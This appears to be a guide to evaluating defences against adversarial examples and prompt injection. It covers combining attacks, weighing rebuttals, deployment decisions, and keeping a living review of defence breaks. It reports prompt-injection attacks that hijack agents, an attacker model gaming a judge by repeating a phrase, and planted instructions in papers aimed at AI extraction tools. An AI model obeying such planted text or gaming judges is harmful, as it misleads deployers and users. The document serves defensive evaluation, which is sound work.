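1. Combine all the valid attacks, input by input.
2. If the combined result is too low for the purpose, check the attacks and any rebuttal for errors. If the attacks hold up, do not rely on the defence.
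3. If the combined result is high enough, estimate how likely a weak defence would be to survive the same tests.
4. Combine that estimate with a starting belief about defences of this kind.
5. Compare the resulting belief with the cost of being wrong.

### Combining attacks input by input

Suppose a classifier labels all 1,000 test images correctly when nobody attacks it. Two papers attack it under the same threat model. One paper's attack fools it on 400 images, which leaves 60% robust accuracy, and the other's fools it on 350, which leaves 65%. The two sets of images only partly overlap, and together they contain 550 images. An attacker who can try both attacks and keep whichever works will succeed on all 550, so robust accuracy is at most 45%. Averaging the two results (62.5%) or taking the lower one (60%) would overstate it.

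Averaging fails here because an attack that misses an image doesn't undo another attack's success on it, whereas the errors in noisy measurements partly cancel out when averaged. Adding a weak attack also raises the average without making the classifier any safer. If a third attack fools the classifier on only 50 images, and the other attacks had already succeeded on all of them, the average rises to 73.3%.

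Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend combining attacks on each input before averaging over inputs. Let $c(a(x))$ be 1 if the model still classifies input $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. For $n$ inputs and a set of attacks $A$, true robust accuracy $R$ satisfies

$$R\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\min_{a\in A}c(a(x))\;\le\;\min_{a\in A}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}c(a(x))$$

In the example, the middle expression is 45% and the one on the right is 60%.

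Many papers publish only totals. Totals of 400 and 350 show only that the attacks together broke between 400 and 750 images. The combined accuracy could be anywhere from 25% to 60%, a range wide enough to justify asking both papers' authors for their results on each image. If the papers used different test images, the best available bound is the lowest valid result, with an allowance for sampling error.

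The gap is usually smaller than in this example. On the 28 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at a budget of about 8/255, combining four attacks lowered accuracy at most 2.2 percentage points below what the best single attack left. Averaging the four results would have caused much larger errors. On one model, the attacks left accuracies of 69.62%, 66.77%, 29.73% and 29.10%, which average 48.8%, but combining the attacks left 26.93%.

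The combined figure assumes that the attacker can find out which attack works, as a white-box attacker can in private. Someone who gets one blind attempt at a live service can't find this out, so the result for the best single attack is a better guide to what that person could achieve.

Combined results also give a fairer comparison between defences. If one defence does better under one attack and its rival does better under another, neither result shows which is more robust. Carlini and colleagues add that researchers should compare new defences with the corrected results of older ones. If later work cut a defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, the comparison should use 80%.

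### When the attack paper is wrong

One false success permanently lowers the combined figure, because no later attack can raise it. Before rejecting a defence, a reader should therefore check that the attack stayed within the stated threat model, ran on the real defence and produced genuine successes.

The amount an attack changed an image usually shows whether it stayed within the threat model the defence claimed. Tramèr and colleagues tested each of the thirteen defences they studied under the threat model its designers had claimed, so the objection that an attack was out of scope does not apply to their results.

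A faulty re-implementation is harder to spot. In the AutoAdvExBench paper, Carlini and colleagues warn that breaking one of their 51 implementations does not definitively break the published defence, because they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings. A break is more convincing if the attackers first reproduced the original paper's results.

When a language model is attacked, the judge may count failed attacks as successes. Nasr and colleagues trained a model to attack StruQ, and it learned to repeat a phrase so often that the defended model would echo it. This earned a high score but showed nothing useful about the defence. Even AgentDojo's automatic checks sometimes failed during the human competition, and the organisers had people decide disputed cases.

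Judges can also make a defence look better than it is. Rando and colleagues describe a defence whose output filter resembles the judge. The filter removes the responses the judge would have flagged, so the defence scores almost perfectly, but harmful responses that both miss still reach the user.

Confirming a successful attack is much easier than confirming that a defence is robust. Anyone with the official model can run the altered images through it, measure the changes and read the labels. If the defence uses randomness, the tester needs to repeat this several times. A working attack on the real system shows that the defence can be broken, even if the paper describing the attack contains other mistakes.

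### Checking a defender's rebuttal

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences before submitting their paper, and offered them code or adversarial examples. One group did not reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked. Their agreement is good evidence that the attacks were sound, because they had a reason to object.

The dispute over SABRE went differently. Carlini printed the defenders' reply in full, so readers can check each point:

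| Defenders' reply | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-free attacks and random noise were outside the threat model | Ask whether the stated attacker could use them | A white-box attacker can ignore the gradient, so both are in scope |
| "Adaptive attack" meant choosing the best of several existing attacks | Look for that definition in the original paper | According to Carlini, the paper never gave it |
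| At a budget of 0.5, successful attacks exist in theory, but an attack might not find them | Ask whether this supports the defence or only explains why the attack failed | It concedes that the test could miss failures |
| Many-step attacks can do worse than one-step attacks because standard code keeps changing images that already fool the model | Keep the best image found and run the test again | If the reply is right, the published accuracy was too high |

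The last two replies may be correct, but they undermine the original result. The defenders also objected that Carlini had used GPT-4 to find errors in their paper. He had checked GPT-4's points himself, and readers can confirm them without any AI model.

One objection justified another test. Carlini had trained the CIFAR-10 model for his second attack himself because the defenders could not supply theirs, and they replied that his version of the defence was incomplete. When they released an official model, he reduced its accuracy to 0% the same day.

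If a rebuttal comes with new code, that code is a new defence. It may deserve a fresh test, but it doesn't restore the claim about the old one. A limit on the threat model counts only if the original paper stated it, since otherwise defenders could exclude any attack after it succeeds. The quickest way to settle most disputes is for the defenders to run the attacker's examples on their own system. Carlini sent SABRE's designers examples from his fourth attack, but reports that they were unwilling to check them despite several requests.

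### How much a failed attack should count

If accuracy stays high enough under the valid attacks, the strength of this evidence for the defence depends on how often the same tests would have exposed a weak one.

A failed attack is better evidence that a defence works if the attacker put in more effort, but only if the extra effort could have helped. Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and that results varied widely between runs. Several fresh starts would probably have been a harder test than one longer run.

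Attacks that share a weakness count as little more than one test. SABRE's paper reported five attacks that its designers called distinct, but four of them follow the gradient, and so does most of the fifth, AutoAttack. One line of code that replaced the useful gradient could therefore weaken nearly all of them. A failed attack by an outside team using a different method adds more evidence. Outsiders are also less likely to share the designers' assumptions. Carlini and colleagues warn that people who have worked hard on a defence easily conclude that an attack failed because the defence is good, when the attack itself contains an error.

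A failed attack also means more if the attacker knew how the defence worked. Carlini and colleagues consider resistance to an attacker unaware of the defence the bare minimum. In a 2017 paper, Carlini and David Wagner tested defences against such an attacker to show that some failed even then. They now regret not making that purpose clear, and ask researchers not to cite the paper to justify testing only against uninformed attackers.

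### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule shows how these judgements affect belief. Let "robust" mean that the defence's true robust accuracy meets the deployer's requirement. Such a defence will pass any valid test, apart from sampling error, because no attack can push measured accuracy below the true value. If $p$ is the reader's belief before the test and $w$ is the share of weak defences that would pass, the belief after a pass is

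$$P(\text{robust}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,w}$$

Suppose a reader starts with a 20% belief that a defence is robust. If 90% of weak defences would pass the test, a pass raises the belief only to $0.2/(0.2+0.8\times0.9)\approx 22\%$. If only 10% would pass, it rises to $0.2/(0.2+0.8\times0.1)\approx 71\%$. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic, as are the starting beliefs below:

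| Share of weak defences that pass | Belief after a pass, starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 22% | 53% |
| 70% | 7% | 26% | 59% |
| 10% | 34% | 71% | 91% |

The 70% row is close to a real case. AutoAttack cut the published accuracy of ten of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested by more than 10 percentage points. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, used alone, would have left seven of those ten within one point of their published accuracy. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, and their designers had probably already tested them with similar attacks. But a new defence has usually passed such tests too, so one more standard gradient attack adds little evidence.

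Repeating a weak test helps only if the repetitions are independent. If the initial belief that a defence works is 20%, passing five independent tests that each let 90% of weak defences through raises it to 30%. Passing five near-copies of one such test raises it only to about 22%. It would take 22 independent weak tests to match the strong one.

The same method applies to a reported break. Suppose the reader is 71% confident that a defence is robust, and a new paper then reports a successful attack. If such a paper would appear for 90% of weak defences and, because of mistakes, for 5% of robust ones, the reader's confidence falls to about 12%. If someone then confirms on the official model that the attack pushes accuracy below the requirement, that confidence falls to practically zero.

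### Where the starting belief comes from

Published results do not give a reliable starting estimate of how likely a defence is to fail. Researchers who re-evaluated defences broke most of them, but they also chose which ones to test. Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that leading conferences had accepted and that clearly illustrated an idea, and they kept only one when they expected two to fail in the same way. They report every defence they selected, so they did not hide any failed attacks. Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, which raised the share of broken defences in their results.

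Athalye and colleagues' sample is closer to a fair one because a conference's reviewers chose most of it, but it covers a single conference and leaves out defences with proofs.

Failed re-evaluations may also go unpublished. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) says publication bias occurs when a study's chance of publication depends on its results. It traces the problem in machine learning both to researchers who don't report negative results and to journals that don't want them, and says the two causes are hard to separate. It proposes that reviewers not see the results.

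Incentives in this field make such bias likely. According to Carlini and colleagues' AutoAdvExBench paper, researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so published attack papers tend to break eight or more at once. Someone who tries to break one defence and fails has even less to publish. Suppose researchers re-test 100 defences and break 60. If they publish all 60 successes but only 10 of the 40 failures, the published success rate will be 86% (60 of 70) instead of 60%.

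Papers that propose defences are selected differently. A designer whose own attack breaks a defence will probably drop or change it, so published defences include robust ones and weak ones that their designers failed to break. Carlini adds that reviewers find a claim of near-perfect robustness more tempting than a small improvement. This favours inflated results, because a faulty evaluation can easily produce a near-perfect score.

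Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, looked for signs of these incentives in 16 review articles on AI security and privacy. The articles cited 644 different attack papers and 518 defence papers. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 2.10 to 1 at security conferences and journals, but only by 1.12 to 1 at AI ones. Zhang argues that an attack needs to work only once, often under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and attacks.

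The totals depend heavily on which reviews Zhang included. A review of black-box attacks cited 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while a review of certified robustness cited 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Counting published papers also can't show how many failed attacks went unpublished. A claim of worst-case security should be tested more strictly than a claim to have found one failure. But Zhang's point about favourable conditions still matters to deployers, who may never face the attacker that a paper assumes.

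Zhang's figures are compatible with Carlini and colleagues' 2019 estimate of ten defence papers for every re-evaluation, because many attack papers introduce a new attack or a new target without re-testing any published defence.

Most defences have probably never had a published re-test. The AutoAdvExBench paper counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective, while its search found 1,652 papers that might propose defences. Many of those papers were false matches, but the gap is so large that the lack of a published break is very weak evidence that a defence is robust.

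The type of defence is a better guide. Zhang and colleagues, who attacked commercial models with altered images, also review image defences and name adversarial training and certificates as the approaches that have survived adaptive tests. Adversarial training becomes harder to use as models grow, and it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Randomised smoothing, which provides certificates, needs a lot of computation, and the distance it certifies is usually too small to cover all the changes that people can't see. A careful variant of adversarial training still deserves more initial confidence than a new way of cleaning up images, since re-evaluators have broken many clean-up defences.

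A reader who can't settle on one starting belief can try several, such as 5% and 50%. If they all lead to the same decision, the choice between them doesn't matter. If they don't, another strong test is more useful than further argument about which starting belief is right.

### Three deployers

The same evidence can justify different decisions, because deployers face different attackers and different losses.

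The first deployer runs an email assistant and expects casual misuse, mostly by people who copy well-known attacks. Static tests suit this purpose, and the main concern is what the defence costs ordinary users. Nasr and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show the trade-off:

| Defence | Static attacks that succeed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 74% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 73% |
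| Model Armor | 28% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 39% |

Adaptive attacks usually beat all four defences, but this deployer can still reasonably add Prompt Sandwiching, which has almost no downside. MELON is worth considering if stopping the remaining static attacks matters more than losing about a fifth of completed tasks. Model Armor would help little here. A deployer using GPT-5 Mini, against which the static attack never succeeded, would have no reason on this evidence to add any defence.

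Carlini and colleagues note that when attacks are rare and errors do little harm, even a small loss of ordinary accuracy may be unacceptable. Suppose a defence lowers an image classifier's accuracy on normal images from 95% to 90% and raises its accuracy on attacked images from 0% to 45%. If all errors are equally harmful, the defence is worth using only when more than 10% of images are attacks. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Since 45% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, the true thresholds may be higher.

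The first deployer should reconsider if it finds in its logs that people are changing their attacks after each failure, if someone releases an easy-to-use tool that beats the defence, or if the assistant becomes able to do something harmful.

The second deployer wants an agent to pay invoices and expects determined thieves. The agent would save $100,000 a year, but a successful attack would cost $1 million. Assume that thieves will succeed once a year if the defence is weak and never if it is robust. With a belief $b$ that the defence is robust, the agent is worth deploying only if

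$$(1-b)\times 1{,}000{,}000<100{,}000,\quad\text{so}\quad b>90\%$$

The 71% belief from the strong test is too low for this deployer to let the agent handle payments. If the defence also passed a second test of equal strength, the belief would rise to 96%, but only if the two tests were truly independent. Until then, the deployer should keep the agent away from payments. One confirmed attack within the threat model should end the plan, even if it works only occasionally, because thieves can keep trying. Rando and colleagues likewise warn that rare successes matter more as models become more capable. The decision could change if a certificate covered the attacks thieves can actually make, or if the system's design prevented outside text from triggering a payment.

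The third deployer has the same agent, but ordinary software caps its total payouts at $50,000 a year, and a person must approve anything beyond that. The agent is worth deploying even if the deployer has no confidence in the defence, because the largest possible loss is smaller than the saving. The defence may still reduce losses.

The cap must cover total payments, because a limit on each payment would let a thief make many small ones. It must also work independently of the model. Another detector is a poor substitute for the cap, since Nasr and colleagues' attacks still got through several guardrails combined. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their errors are unrelated, but an attacker looks for text that passes both. This deployer should reconsider if the agent gains access to anything the cap doesn't cover, such as customer records, or if the people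 approving payments start to accept every request.

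## Keeping a literature review current

Each deployer decides on the evidence available at the time, and a later attack can invalidate that decision. A team that relies on published defences therefore needs a routine for finding new results and revising its conclusions.

Medical researchers have measured how long the conclusions of systematic reviews last. In a systematic review, reviewers search for every relevant study by a stated method and weigh the results together. Kaveh Shojania's team followed 100 of these reviews for *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) to see when new evidence called for an update. The signals for an update included a change of at least 50% in a treatment's measured effect and new information about harm. The median review lasted 5.5 years without a signal, but 23% had one within two years of publication and 7% already had one when they were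 published. Reviews whose studies had disagreed went out of date about twice as fast as the others.

When the team counted from the last search instead of from publication, only 11% of reviews had a signal that they needed updating within two years. Part of a review's useful life passes before it is published, so readers should check the date of the last search.

A defence can fail even before it is presented. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, reported breaking two versions of SABRE about two weeks before the conference where it was due to appear.

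### Living reviews in medicine

Elliott and colleagues proposed keeping some reviews permanently up to date in *Living Systematic Reviews* (2014). At the time, new results took 2.5 to 6.5 years to reach a published review, according to *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature*. *Living systematic review* (2017) defines a living review as one that researchers continually update with relevant evidence as it becomes available.

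Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews in medicine, advises review teams to search the main databases every month and decide in advance when to add new studies to the review (Cochrane, 2019). This method suits a question only if a decision depends on the answer, the current evidence is uncertain, and new studies are likely to change the conclusion. Questions about a defence that someone is using or about to buy usually meet all three conditions. The team can stop updating the review when any of them no longer holds.

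Many living reviews lapse. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID-19 Living Systematic Reviews*, checked the 25 that Cochrane published during the pandemic. By June 2023, 13 had never been updated and only four had been updated more than once. For 16 reviews of treatment or prevention, De Silva and colleagues found 241 relevant trials, 119 of which the reviews had missed. About 40% of the missing trials came out after a review was submitted but before it was published.

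Six reviews planned updates every four to six months, but only one kept to that schedule. In interviews, authors blamed editorial delays, lost funding, declining commitment and the number of search results they had to screen. Most thought their conclusions still held, but they had no easy way to tell readers so.

A living review can last longer than that. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review*, by Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, describes one with monthly searches and three full updates in two years. A security team can avoid the editorial delays by keeping its review on an internal page, but the work will still need paid time and a question narrow enough to keep up with.

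### What carries over to adversarial defences

Garner, Hopewell and colleagues (2016), in *When and how to update systematic reviews*, recommend deciding whether to update a review in three steps. The team first asks whether the question still matters and whether the original review was sound. It then looks for new studies and methods, and finally judges whether they would change the review's findings or credibility.

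This procedure works for defences too. A new method can justify updating a review even when there are no new defences to add. In medicine, a Cochrane review had found "no significant difference" in malaria between people taking iron and people taking a placebo. An update that graded the certainty of the evidence could conclude that iron does not cause extra malaria. In adversarial machine learning, AutoAttack had a similar effect when it lowered the scores of dozens of published defences.

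A well-known study may also belong in the review even if it does not change its conclusions. Garner and colleagues cite a deworming trial with two million children, which confirmed what a review had already found. Readers would have distrusted the review if it had left the trial out.

In medicine, Garner and colleagues give low priority to conclusions that already have high certainty. Reviewers need to adapt this rule for adversarial defences. A confirmed break is the most certain kind of conclusion, because nothing can make that version of the defence secure again. A defence that has survived every attack so far could still fail, so most of the searching should go to defences that people still trust.

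Attackers can also read a defence paper and design around it, so a team should keep private which of the listed defences it uses.

Preprints on adversarial defences deserve faster action than preprints in medicine. A reader can often check a reported attack within a day by running its examples on the official model, but can't repeat a drug trial. If the examples fool the model, that is stronger evidence of a break than peer review. Preprints that report a new defence need more caution, because a failed attack is much harder to interpret.

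### Setting up the review

1. Write down one question, the decision that depends on it, and the threat model. For example, "Can any published defence stop an agent from obeying instructions planted in outside text, if the attacker knows the defence and can keep trying?" This question excludes jailbreaks and image attacks.
2. Save the exact searches, with their databases and dates. One set should use the names of the defences, and another should combine terms for the type of defence with words such as "adaptive attack", "bypass", "circumvent" and "re-evaluation".
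3. List every paper that cites each defence in the review, and set an alert for new ones.
4. Watch the places where breaks appear. These include the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the security conferences IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, CCS and NDSS, and the machine-learning and security listings on the preprint server arXiv.
5. Put one person in charge of the schedule, and have a second person check every change of status.
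6. Decide in advance what will end the review, such as the team no longer using any of the listed defences.

A named owner matters because monthly work is easy to postpone. Before a team commits to a living review, Cochrane advises it to consider whether it has someone to manage the project and how many search results it expects each month. If the review covers 20 defences and each gains ten citing papers a month, reading the 200 titles and abstracts at half a minute each takes 100 minutes. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* warns that this load grows with successive updates.

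### Finding the paper that reports a break

Readers rarely learn from a defence paper that someone has broken the defence. The paper usually predates the attack, the conference doesn't update its copy, and the authors have little reason to publicise the failure. Chen and colleagues, however, now acknowledge Meta-SecAlign's weakness in their paper.

Searching for the defence's name can also miss the later paper. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in a paper whose title names none of them. The text of Carlini's blog post identifies SABRE only by its conference and year. But a paper that attacks a defence will almost always cite it, so the list of citing papers is the best place to start.

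Most citing papers mention the defence only in passing. A quick way to sort them is to search each one for the defence's name and check whether it appears in a results table. A successful attack on the defence may be reported in a paper about something else. For example, Peng and colleagues' paper on SecOPD also reports a successful attack on Meta-SecAlign, which was included only for comparison.

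Citation lists leave out blog posts and many informal reports, so the owner should also check:

- the newest version of the defence's own paper
- the code's release notes and reported problems
- leaderboards that record the best known attack, as RobustBench does
- the websites of researchers who often re-test defences

If none of these leads to a test, a short email to the designers may. The review should also record the date of an unsuccessful search, because "no break found by 1 December" is more useful than "no known break".

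### The evidence table

Each row of the table covers one version of a defence and one claim about it. If the same defence makes claims about two perturbation budgets, it needs two rows. The status follows from rules that the team sets before it looks at the results:

| Status | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Untested by others | Only the designers have tested this version |
| Survived | Outsiders ran a strong adaptive attack within the claimed threat model, and the result fell by no more than 5 percentage points |
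| Weakened | A valid attack lowered the result by more than that, but over half the claimed protection remains |
| Broken | A valid attack left half the claimed protection or less |
| Attacked only outside its scope | Every successful outside attack broke the limits of the claimed threat model, and nobody has run a strong test within them |

The 5-point margin and the halfway line are conventions, and a deployer with strict requirements may want tighter ones. The status alone doesn't determine whether to use a defence, since one marked "survived" may still be too weak for the purpose and one marked "weakened" may be good enough. Out-of-scope attacks should go in the notes even if the defence has survived tests within its scope, because real attackers may use them.

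These are rows for three real defences:

| Defence and version | Threat model | Original result | Strongest re-evaluation | Who ran it, and when | Code | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model | White-box, 8/255 per pixel value | 47.04% robust accuracy | 44.04% | Croce and Hein, 2020 | Public | Survived |
| DiffPure on CIFAR-10, one purification per image | White-box, 8/255 per pixel value | 70.64% robust accuracy | 46.88% | *DiffAttack*, 2023 | Public | Weakened |
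| Meta-SecAlign, in an agent | Attacker controls text in outside data | About 2% ASR | 96% ASR | Nasr and colleagues, October 2025 | Public | Broken |

DiffPure keeps about two-thirds of its claimed accuracy, so it counts as weakened. A claim about attackers who can submit the same image ten times would need a separate row with a worse status.

Now suppose a team is asking whether training can stop a language model from obeying planted instructions. Its conclusion changes as rows arrive:

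| Date | New evidence | Status | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | Meta-SecAlign's designers report about 2% ASR | Untested by others | Promising, so try it where a hijacked agent can do little harm |
| October 2025 | Nasr and colleagues reach 96% ASR | Broken | Training has not stopped a capable attacker |
| 2026 | New row for SecOPD, with 9.0% ASR against a trained attacker | Untested by others | Training can sharply reduce one strong attacker's success, so arrange an outside test |

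If the team had closed its review in October 2025, it would still believe that training doesn't help. The SecOPD row changes that conclusion but doesn't yet justify trusting an agent with payments, because only SecOPD's creators have tested the defence.

### Update triggers and the change log

Shojania's team decided in advance what would signal that a review needed updating. A new trial counted as "pivotal" if it was at least three times the size of the largest earlier one or appeared in one of five leading medical journals (Shojania, 2007). The size rule transfers fairly well to adversarial defences, since a team could flag any attack that uses three times as many queries as earlier ones. But an important break of a defence may first appear on a personal website, so the journal rule transfers badly.

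For a team that has a defence in use, reasonable triggers are:

| Event | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reports an attack within a listed defence's scope | Check the attack and revise the status | One week, or one day if failure would be costly |
| The designers release new code or weights | Add a row marked "untested by others" | Before installing the new version |
| A new general attack beats the standard one | Run it on every defence marked "survived" | Next monthly check |
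| A paper is corrected or withdrawn | Recheck every row that relies on it | One week |
| The protected system gains new powers or users | Compare its attackers with the threat models in the table | Before the change goes live |
| None of these | Repeat the full search and reread the question | Every six months |

A trigger for updating a review should start an assessment, not automatically change the conclusion. Garner and colleagues found mechanical rules for updating unworkable. The search frequency can also change. The protocol for *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19* set weekly searches, with a committee deciding each month whether they were still necessary.

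The change log shows readers how the current conclusion differs from the last one. Akl, Khabsa and colleagues (2024), in *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, set out what authors should report in each version. A log entry for defences, adapted from their guidance, needs a version number, the search date, the event that prompted the update, the rows that changed, and any change in method. If a method changed, the entry should also state whether the team applied the new method to older rows.

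Akl and colleagues also ask authors to say so when nothing has changed. Otherwise, readers can't tell a recently checked review from an unmaintained one. Between versions, a short notice can list new papers awaiting assessment. Only one of the 20 Cochrane reviews still in living mode gave readers access to evidence found after publication. Old versions should stay available so people can see what the team knew when it made a decision.

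### Papers and code that change

A paper can change its title between versions. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* at a workshop. Rando and colleagues then presented it at ICML in 2026 as *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Both abstracts open with the same sentences.

A reviewer who matches papers by title would count two versions with different titles as separate works, and might take them for independent support. A citation index can also list them separately and divide the citing papers between the two entries, so the review's owner should check both. The preprint server keeps one identifier for all versions of a paper, along with their dates, so the review should record that identifier, the version number and the date someone read it.

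The new title is also stronger than the paper's argument. In the 2026 abstract, Rando and colleagues still warn only that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress", so citing the title as a finding presents a possibility as a fact.

Code versions matter even more, because a result applies only to the code the evaluator ran. Carlini's post, first published on 6 May 2024, broke two versions of SABRE. In late May the designers released a third version, which changed about 300 lines in ways the paper didn't describe, and he updated the post with a break of that version too. A reader who saved only the first copy of the post might think the third version had fixed the problem. In the evidence table, each release would have its own row, and the designers' original result would appear only beside code that reproduces it.

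### Auto-ART's synthesis of nine sources

Teams can start from an existing review of the field if there is one. In his April 2026 paper on AUTO-ART, Talluri compares nine sources from 2020 to 2026 and lists what they agree on, where they conflict and which assumptions they leave untested. The list of assumptions is the most useful part because he explains what would follow if each one were false. For example, if a fixed set of attacks does not represent safety, every leaderboard ranking is valid only for a limited time. A living review could attach a similar note to each conclusion.

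Talluri's synthesis draws on nine sources, which is very few for a field in which the AutoAdvExBench search found 1,652 possible defence papers. He gives criteria for choosing the sources but describes no search, so a reader can't tell what he left out. He describes all nine as peer-reviewed in his abstract, but his table lists one as a software toolkit with no conference paper. None of the nine re-evaluates defences against prompt injection, so the synthesis offers little to someone choosing such a defence. He acknowledges that a larger set of papers might contradict his rankings.

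Talluri also identifies five contradictions that he says "cannot simultaneously hold". In two, one side is labelled only "Prior" or "Users" and has no source among the nine. Two more set Croce and Hein's work against research on other kinds of attack. Croce and Hein tested defences within each defence's stated perturbation budget, while Dai and colleagues tested them against attacks outside those budgets. Comparing the threat models would have shown that both results can be true.

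Some of the figures also need checking. The abstract gives 23.5 percentage points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness. In the results section, that figure is the drop from the usual single-norm score to the worst case, and the gap from the average is 11.2 points. Talluri also writes that Croce and Hein lowered the accuracy of more than 50 models by over 10 points, but they did so for 20 of 58 results. He credits *DiffHammer* and *SoundnessBench* to the wrong lead authors. The synthesis is a reasonable reading list, but a reviewer should take every number from the original paper.

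### Using AI to search and extract

Screening search results was one of the tasks that slowed Cochrane's living reviews, and software can do much of it. *AI-Augmented Clearinghouse to Facilitate Evidence-Based Decision-Making and Social Spending* describes automated alerts and web scrapers that find new studies, and machine-learning tools that select the relevant ones and extract their data.

Error rates from medical reviews are a poor guide for this field, where the only report that a defence was broken may be one row of a comparison table. The closest evidence comes from related tasks and is mixed. The agents that Fang and colleagues used to rebuild attacks often missed the published success rates by several points, but GPT-4 caught errors in the SABRE paper. A team should therefore measure how well its tool does on its own question.

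The team can test a search tool by mixing papers known to report breaks into ordinary results and counting how many of the known papers it finds. Even if the tool finds all 30 in a test set of 30, it could still be missing about 10% of such papers. The test set should include difficult cases, such as a paper that names the defence only in a table.

Reading a sample of the rejected papers is a weaker check. Suppose the tool keeps 20 papers out of 2,000, and a person reads 300 of the rejected ones and finds none that are relevant. Up to 1% of the rejected papers could still be relevant, which is about 20 papers, as many as the tool kept.

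Comparing two separate searches gives a rough estimate of what both missed. If a keyword search finds 12 breaks, a citation search finds 15 and nine appear in both, the estimated total is

$$\frac{12\times 15}{9}=20$$

Together the searches found 18 papers, so about two are probably missing. The formula assumes that the searches are independent, but in practice both tend to find the same prominent papers, which makes the estimate too low.

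A tool that extracts results from papers may confuse accuracy on unaltered images with accuracy under attack, or copy a figure from the abstract that the results section contradicts. It should return the exact passage or table row behind each number, along with the paper's version, so that a person can check the number against its source. Two numbers usually decide a defence's status, so for 20 defences one person can check all 40 by hand and spot-check the less important fields.

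Hidden instructions in a paper could also make the tool ignore a break or report a better result, so the tool should not be able to change a status. The log should record the tool's name and version. Because companies can change hosted models without notice, the owner should repeat the test with known papers at every scheduled review.
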